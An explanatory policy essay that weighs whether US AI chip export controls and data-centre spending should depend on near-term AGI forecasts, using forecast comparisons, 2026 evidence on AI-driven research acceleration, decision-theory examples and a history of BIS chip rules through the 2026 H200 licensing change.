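# Should chip export controls and data-centre investment be based on the expectation of near-term AGI?

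## AGI forecasts, chip controls and data centres: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Many people who build AI systems expect it within a few years, and this expectation has become one reason for two large policies. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China, and companies and governments in America and elsewhere are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Both policies also have other justifications, because armies and ordinary customers already have uses for existing AI. But the strength of the case for each depends partly on when AGI arrives.

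Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across all cognitive fields, which is a stronger notion than AGI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that it could arrive in three to five years if "scaling laws" continue to hold, as many leaders of AI companies believe they will. According to these laws, a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as its size, training data and compute (the computing power used to train and run it) grow. Scaling means improving AI by adding compute and data with broadly the same methods. If scaling is enough to produce AGI, chips are a scarce input and a lead in them is very valuable. That lead is probably less valuable if AGI needs new ideas first.

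A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some milestone near it, will arrive. Timelines under about five years count as short and those over about ten years as long, but a single year is a poor way to state one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its authors later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. This is consistent because the possible dates have a long tail to the right, so more than half of the probability can fall after the most likely year. For a policy meant to run for ten years, the useful number is the probability that AGI arrives within those ten years.

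### When AI can do it, when people use it, when it pays

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, separates three stages that discussions of AGI often conflate. Capability existence is the moment when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

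The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

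A company can earn money from AI long before AGI, and it could also have AGI on its own servers but earn nothing from it for a while because of regulation or its own caution. Data-centre investors need customers, so the dates that matter to them are those of deployment and its economic effects. For chip controls meant to keep a dangerous capability from a rival state, the date that matters is when the capability exists, even if nobody ever sells the system. That date may come before AGI, since Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research. They would therefore tie security measures to capability, and let labour and education policy follow the observed economic effects.

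### How far the forecasts differ

Recent forecasts from four much-cited sources run from 2027 into the next century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, gives the earliest dates. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Its latest results appeared in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus pools its users' predictions, and its dates below come from its July 2026 list of AGI questions. The AI Impacts figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues still treated as the most recent large survey in early 2026.

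| Source | Milestone and conditions | Date (median unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Same assumption | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
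| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", by the site's own criteria | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, by the site's own criteria | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts survey | High-level machine intelligence: machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
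| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Differing definitions account for much of the spread in AGI forecasts. A single AI Impacts survey gives one date for machines outperforming humans at every task and another, 69 years later, for the full automation of jobs. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in one place by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another they list it as an effect of question wording. It is hard to see which jobs would take another seven decades to automate once machines outperform humans at every task. If the gap instead reflects wording, the dates are a less reliable basis for planning. Metaculus must eventually resolve its questions, so it uses criteria that can be checked, and these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

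Definitions do not fully explain the differences between forecasts. TED-AI looks at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, since it compares AI with top experts and not with the 90th percentile of a profession. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds of arriving before 2028, roughly two decades earlier than the institute's medians. Some of that gap comes from timing, because the institute ran its survey in April and May, before the evidence that led the AI Futures group to change its forecasts. Some also comes from the group's assumptions. The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes them awkward to use when deciding on export controls, which are meant to slow some countries' progress. The rest of the gap looks like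 factual disagreement.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts did too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a reason to give somewhat less weight to median forecasts that put AGI late. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because it has not arrived and no forecast of its date can yet be confirmed.

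A weakness of the early forecasts is that they change a lot. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had dropped from about 2030 to 2027, the blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

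The methods behind the November dates give results that differ by a year or more. One extrapolates "research taste", meaning an AI's judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates how much faster employees say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulated histories that match the latest measurements of AI's contribution. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model had 33. It also showed that changing one parameter of the larger model could shift the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of task an AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. The AI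 Futures Project has since added two other ways of fixing the date, coding speed-up and revenue, partly to avoid this problem.

### The evidence of 2026 on the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the AI Futures group more than anything else in November. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. One main piece of evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the assessment as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口*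 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of it today. Progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues work with the same figure, though less than three months earlier even their most bullish author had put the chance of reaching it by November at under 4%. They stress that a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times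 as productive as without AI. Those numbers come from informal polls and interviews and may be too high, but one would expect productivity to rise more than overall progress if experiments need compute and time as well as labour.

There are good reasons to treat this finding with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be read in several ways. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. The finding also covers only one company and, in METR's phrase, "well specified tasks". Outsiders can't easily see the acceleration either. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models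 alone would fit a single jump in an otherwise steady pace; ruling that out requires Anthropic's unreleased models.

Task length is the other popular measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In December 2025 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. By May 2026 the estimate in METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can hardly measure further progress.

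The length of task that AI can complete also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI manages software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's figure when the results are easy and cheap to check, but two to three times shorter than METR's on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. That is a 40- to 60-fold difference between the two kinds of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports this point with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't released any of comparable detail. He and METR are therefore looking at different companies and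 tasks, and both may be right.

Anthropic has published the most direct figure for AI's share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, while humans supervised the work itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the figure some outside support, because METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Humans still direct the work, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

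These measurements, including the critical ones, are evidence against the claim that AI reached a plateau in 2026, since even Naam's data show task lengths growing. But they don't establish that AGI is imminent, because they don't show that rapid progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the messier tasks that make up the rest of economically valuable work.

### Chips, licences and data centres

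An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many simple calculations at the same time, as training and running a neural network requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for rendering images. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones; AMD and Google design others, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, using memory chips that come mostly from South Korea and lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. Because there are so few companies at each step, a handful of governments can interrupt the supply. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. The American compute advantage over China, meaning the ratio of their AI computing power, was therefore five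 to one.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets technical thresholds, for example on a chip's processing performance. A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold to a restricted destination has to apply for a licence, and the bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. American rules also reach many products that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them. Chip controls also cover the machines that make chips, and the US government has revised the controls repeatedly since October 2022. Because a chip licence governs where the hardware goes, a company may be able to get around it through remote access, renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the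 chips.

An AI data centre consists of servers that hold the chips, a network that lets thousands of chips work on one model, cooling equipment, a power supply and a grid connection. The build-out is the construction of all of these. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. Not all of it is for AI. By comparison, Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research and development at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private companies are taking most of the financial risk, but the public shares it through the grid, tax breaks and the effects a bad outcome would have on the wider economy.

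These policies have effects over very different periods. In five years, a chip sold or withheld today will be well behind the best available. A grid connection will still be useful in twenty years. Ten years may be enough for China to build much of the chip industry that the controls deny it. Which of these policies would change if AGI were expected five or ten years earlier or later?

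## Comparing policies when the arrival date is unknown

Suppose a policy brings a net gain B if AGI comes soon and a net loss C if it comes late, both compared with not adopting it. If p is the probability that AGI comes soon, the expected value of adopting the policy is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when p exceeds C/(B + C), the policy's break-even probability.

With B = 10 and C = 2, the break-even is 2/12, or 1 in 6. A government could think AGI will probably come late and still be right to adopt the policy. If C is 8 instead, the break-even rises to 8/18, or about 44%. These numbers are illustrative, and B and C are hard to estimate for any real policy.

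The formula helps show which disagreements about timelines affect the choice of policy. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. At 20%, the policy with C = 2 is worth 0.4 and the one with C = 8 is worth −4.4. Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 is also above the break-even probability for C = 2, but the range includes values on both sides of the break-even for C = 8. Ord and the AI Futures group could therefore agree on the policy with C = 2 despite their disagreement about AGI, but they would have to settle more of that disagreement before they could agree on the one with C = 8.

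### A full range of dates

"Soon" and "late" are crude categories. A fuller calculation takes each possible arrival date t, multiplies the policy's payoff v(t) at that date by the date's probability p(t), and adds up the results:

V = Σ p(t) × v(t)

One of the terms has to cover the possibility that AGI never arrives.

The probabilities in the table below are Daniel Kokotajlo's as of March 2026, before his group moved its predicted dates earlier. They are for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts, and Ord divided them by presidential term. The payoffs are invented and describe a policy that needs a few years to take full effect and does harm if AGI is far away.

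| AGI arrives | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the current presidential term | 28% | 4 | 1.12 |
| In the next term | 35% | 10 | 3.50 |
| In the term after that | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Later | 24% | −8 | −1.92 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.70 |

Someone who planned only for the most likely period would value this policy at 10, but its expected value is 2.7. A more sceptical forecaster, who assigned probabilities of 10%, 15%, 15% and 60% to the same four periods, would calculate an expected value of −2.9 and reject the policy.

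The policy is worth less if AGI arrives in the current term than if it arrives in the next, because it will have had less time to work. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that many of their own recommendations might not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. Expecting AGI sooner can therefore weaken the case for a policy that acts slowly.

A median date isn't enough to decide whether to adopt a policy, because it leaves out how the probability is spread on either side. Two forecasters could both have a median of ten years from now, while one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years and the other gives it 5%. If "soon" means within five years, the policy with B = 10 and C = 2 is worth 1.6 to the first forecaster and −1.4 to the second. Kokotajlo's median in March was 2030, but he saw a 10% chance that AGI would take more than about 25 years.

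Policies meant to change the pace of AI can also change the probabilities used to evaluate them. Export controls may delay AGI in one country, and data centres may bring it forward in another. Evaluating such a policy therefore requires comparing the expected outcome with it and without it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a particular investment or diplomatic strategy. Most published timelines don't answer such questions.

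### Choosing without probabilities

Experts disagree about p, but a government could average their distributions. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse. If two equally credible forecasters put p at 50% and 10%, the average is 30%, which is high enough to justify the policy with C = 2 but not the one with C = 8. Someone still has to decide how credible each expert is.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the more general problem. A decision maker can begin by discarding every dominated option. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. There is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, because the best action usually differs between states. Maximising expected value is a reasonable rule, but it requires assigning probabilities to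 the states.

Minimax regret is a rule that doesn't. The regret of a policy in a given state is the gap between its result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved there. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to compare climate policies across models that disagree. In the example with B = 10, the regrets are:

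| Choice | AGI soon | AGI late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, if C = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adopt, if C = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Do not adopt | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret favours adoption in both cases, because 2 and 8 are both less than 10. Expected value favours adoption only if p is above about 17% for C = 2, or about 44% for C = 8. If C were 12, minimax regret would favour rejecting the policy even at p = 70%, when its expected value is 3.4.

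With only two choices and two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value with p set to 50%. So a government that adopts this rule to avoid arguing about timelines acts as if AGI were as likely to come soon as late. A 50% probability is far above Ord's estimate for the next five years.

The rule can favour partial adoption when a government can choose the scale of a policy. If payoffs are proportional to scale, adopting a fraction x leaves a regret of (1 − x)B if AGI comes soon and xC if it comes late. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = B/(B + C). For C = 8, this means adopting 56% of the policy, which reduces the largest regret from 8 to 4.4. Maximising expected value would mean adopting all or none of the policy, except at the break-even point. Real payoffs are often not proportional to scale, though. A ban on half of the suitable chips might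 achieve almost nothing if buyers can switch to the other half.

Minimax regret also depends heavily on which states are listed. Adding one far-fetched scenario in which the policy loses 50 makes the rule reject the policy, however unlikely that scenario is. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with a written summary, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as one of 14 common mistakes. Ord is mainly criticising the influence of regret as a feeling. People avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work obsolete. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. A 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first still leaves the book with 80% of its expected value.

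Formal regret also counts what one loses by not writing the book. Suppose the book is worth 10 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes soon, while a quick project is worth 1 either way. The largest regret is 1 for the book, if AI comes soon, and 9 for the quick project, if AI comes late, so minimax regret also favours the book. Ord's complaint applies to the formal rule mainly when there is good evidence that the worst case is unlikely.

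For most decisions, it seems better to calculate the break-even point first and compare it with the range of credible forecasts. Minimax regret is needed only if the forecasts fall on both sides of that point, in which case the regrets at least show how bad each mistake would be.

### When it pays to wait

So far we have compared acting now with never acting, but governments and investors can often decide later. Option value is the value of being able to wait for more information before deciding. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

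Building the factory now gives revenue with a present value of $1,100, for a profit of $300. The usual rule, which is to invest when the present value exceeds the cost, would favour building now. But the firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. The chance of a rise is 50%, so today's value of this plan is 0.5 × ($1,500 − $800/1.1), or about $386. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the revenue lost in the first year would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

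The same reasoning applies to an AGI policy. If B = 10, C = 8, p = 50% and the cost cannot be recovered, adopting the policy now has an expected value of 1. Suppose instead that the government waits a year, learns for certain whether AGI is near, and adopts the policy only if it is. Waiting is worth half of whatever gain remains after the delay, so it is better if more than 2 of the original 10 remains. With C = 2, adopting now is worth 4 and waiting is better only if more than 8 remains, so there is much less reason to wait when a policy's cost is low.

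A year of waiting is unlikely to be this informative. Ord argues in a piece for Forethought that the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until the events are under way, when only blunt responses will be possible. That may be a little too strong, since the evidence of 2026 moved some forecasts by years. But such information is noisy, and it has value only if it could change the decision.

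*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that decides how an AI company divides its compute between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The regulator must fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works, and Gan uses minimax regret to choose them. Among the rules he tested, the regulator loses little by committing early unless safety research also makes models more capable. In that case, knowing more would change which divisions of compute were feasible. The result comes from simulations of one scenario, so the general point that information matters more when it would change the feasible options is more reliable than the particular finding.

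There is also an option between acting fully and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, treats a pilot as distinct from both full deployment and delay. A pilot has an upfront cost, but the company learns from it and can still decide later whether to deploy. A data-centre developer might similarly secure land and a grid connection before ordering chips. According to the paper, which draws on earlier work, a staged decision is a real option only if the later choice is genuine and the possible loss is limited. A government that introduces a "temporary" control it could never lift in practice has committed itself from the start.

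Both the costs of a policy and the harm it prevents may be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes these as two opposing effects. A power company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act early even if the policy fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Chip controls have both features. A government can't easily recall chips it has let a rival buy, and it can't undo the chip industry that a rival builds in response to controls.

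Greater uncertainty can favour either delay or immediate action. In Pindyck's basic model, uncertainty about the future cost of pollution raises the level of harm at which action becomes worthwhile. Saphores and Carr find that when uncertainty about the environment itself is large enough, polluters should cut emissions immediately. So not knowing when AGI will arrive is not in itself a reason to wait. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse, acting too early or acting too late.

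### When a rival can move first

A firm loses the option to wait if it expects a competitor to enter a market that has room for only one firm. Pindyck points out that the ordinary investment rule then applies again. In the widget example, a firm that had to choose between building now and never building would build, because $300 is better than nothing. Losing the option to wait likewise lowers the required probability for the AGI policy to C/(B + C), but the policy is still a bad one if the probability is below that.

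The size of B also depends on what a rival might do, because not acting may lead to something worse than the present situation. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and both suffer if the AGI causes a catastrophe. In simplified form, let the prize be V, the cost of deployment I, and each player's expected loss from catastrophe L. A player who deploys first gets V − I − L, and one whose rival deploys first gets −L. The difference is V − I, so L has no effect on the choice. If V − I is 4 and L is 20, deploying first gives −16 and losing the race gives −20. Each player would therefore deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

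This result rests on strong assumptions. L cancels out only if the rival will certainly deploy and the catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. If waiting made either deployment safer, L would matter again. Tan also discusses models that reach different conclusions. In Weeds (2002), rivals may both hold back if the technology is risky and its value volatile enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and his are already in it. Which conclusion applies therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China could still agree to hold back.

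Chips and data centres are also several steps away from deploying AGI, so a country that falls a year behind in buying chips has not necessarily lost. Ord explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If AI began to speed up its own development sharply, the leader could soon be effectively many years ahead. He thinks such an acceleration is credible but unlikely. Waiting becomes riskier for a government as the probability of this acceleration rises.

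### Is it worse to be unprepared than over-prepared?

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be worse than being over-prepared. In the formula, this means they think B is so much larger than C that even a small p justifies preparing. Sarma and colleagues present this argument and reasons not to give it too much weight.

If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government has not prepared, it could face dangerous systems without safeguards and lose ground to better organised countries. If AI arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and for ways to test and monitor AI, which would be useful anyway. With B = 100 and C = 2, the break-even probability is about 2%, and few forecasters would put the chance of AGI within ten years that low.

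Part of the reply is that C is larger than it looks. Money and attention devoted to early AGI cannot go to present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and make it harder to use existing AI for defence. It may also discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. These losses are spread over many people and years, whereas a failure to prepare would be obvious and easy to blame on someone. Officials are therefore likely to underestimate C even if they estimate B fairly.

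Sarma and colleagues also object that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Whatever C is, the break-even is close to zero if B is large enough, and there is no limit to how large a catastrophe one can imagine. But analysts disagree about whether the race to AGI is itself the greatest danger, and if it is, a policy that intensifies the race could have an enormous C. So a comparison that includes the worst outcome of inaction also has to include the worst outcome of the policy.

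The argument is strongest for measures that are cheap, keep most of their value if AGI is late, and would be hard to put together in a hurry. Sarma and colleagues accept it for testing whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities, where they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Ord's volcano comparison, from the essay and the interview, also fits. If there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the town should certainly have an evacuation plan, but that doesn't mean everyone should leave today. Chip controls and large data centres are much more expensive than an evacuation plan, so showing that the asymmetry holds for them requires actual estimates of B and C.

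Even when a policy's possible gain exceeds its possible loss, that asymmetry justifies only the parts of the policy that produce it. Suppose that the policy with B = 10 and C = 8 has two stages. The first loses 2 if AGI is late and gains 8 if it is soon, so its break-even probability is 20%. The second loses another 6 if AGI is late and gains only another 2 if it is soon, so its break-even is 75%. At p = 50%, the whole policy has an expected value of 1, but the first stage alone has an expected value of 3. A government that restricts the most advanced chips should therefore make a separate case for restricting older ones, and an investor should make a separate case for each additional data centre.

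## How far US chip controls have rested on expectations of AGI

The benefit of a chip control, and so its break-even probability, depends on what the control is for. American officials have given three kinds of reasons. If the aim is to keep today's AI out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work, a control can be worth having even if AGI never arrives. Keeping a general lead in technology also has some value on any AGI timeline. But if the aim is to reach AGI before China does, a control may achieve little unless AGI comes before China can make enough chips of its own.

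The published reasons for chip controls are imperfect evidence of what officials believed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so it would be odd for a rule to cite a forecast of AGI. An official who expected AGI by 2030 might still have justified a rule by citing missiles. It therefore helps to compare the stated reason for each rule with what the rule did.

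### October 2022 to May 2025: from weapons to advanced AI

BIS has justified the 2022 and 2023 chip controls with concerns that apply to AI that already exists. The first of the current controls, on 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and parts for supercomputers. BIS said at the time that China was using such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. In a later press release, BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage".

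Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason in a speech three weeks before the rules were issued. He argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". This argument for general technological superiority doesn't depend on AGI arriving by any particular date.

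Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, has argued that belief in scaling drove the 2022 controls. The technical thresholds partly support him. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Fast connections matter most when thousands of chips work on one problem, as in training a large model. But the rules also defined a supercomputer by its speed at 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Physicists need that precision for simulations, including nuclear weapons simulations, whereas AI developers mostly train models at lower precision. The drafters seem to have had both uses in mind. Miller may well be right about what officials privately thought, but they could have believed that larger models would be more useful to an army without expecting AGI soon.

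Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a condition, so those chips needed a licence too. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the controls on chipmaking machines at the same time. BIS also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its trade blacklist, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS made these changes after learning how companies were getting around the first version of the rules, and its stated aim was still to deny China a military advantage.

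By December 2024 the controls were more openly aimed at AI itself. New rules covered high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that AI chips don't sit idle. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. It would have required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI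 from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and to the chips needed to train such models.

This rule depended on scaling more than any of the others. It singled out models by how much compute was used to train them, regardless of what their owners used them for. The rule makes most sense if one expects the next generations of models to be considerably more dangerous than existing ones. One can expect that without predicting AGI by a certain year, since dangerous capabilities may come before AGI.

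The rule never had any practical effect. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. It did not argue that AGI was further away than the Biden administration had thought.

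### The case for selling H200s

One senior official did make an argument about AGI. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that their developers kept overtaking one another. Sacks also vocally supported looser chip controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

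Sacks's statement is mainly about what happens as AI approaches AGI, though it is sometimes read as predicting a long timeline. AGI could arrive in 2028 without giving the first company to reach it a lasting lead. For export policy, that would have a similar effect to a long timeline, since a few months' advantage matters much less if rivals can catch up. The evidence since then is mixed. METR's finding that progress has sped up at Anthropic counts against Sacks's view, because such acceleration could let a leader pull away. But observers saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between freely downloadable models and the best American ones.

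The administration changed its policy on particular chips several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. A few months later it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, though one generation behind the company's best. He said this would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, who would receive 25% of the proceeds.

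BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. Until then it had presumed it would refuse licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Under the new policy it considers each application on its merits, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

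The background section of the formal rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. Sullivan had given almost the same reason for withholding chips, whereas Kessler wanted to preserve the lead by selling some of them and keeping foreign customers attached to American products. Maintaining a general lead in technology is therefore too vague an aim to settle whether to export a particular chip. Someone who expects AGI within two years has reason to worry most about the compute that China gains, while someone who expects it in twenty has more reason to care about keeping foreign customers.

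The January rule caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each batch, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. The cap keeps China behind the United States in each approved product, but it doesn't set the size of the overall American advantage in compute, because American companies also buy newer chips that China can't.

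The 25% charge is legally an import tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government collects it when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff increase uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing policy. The charge is hard to explain as a way of winning a race to AGI, since 25% of the chips' price would do little to make up for losing that race.

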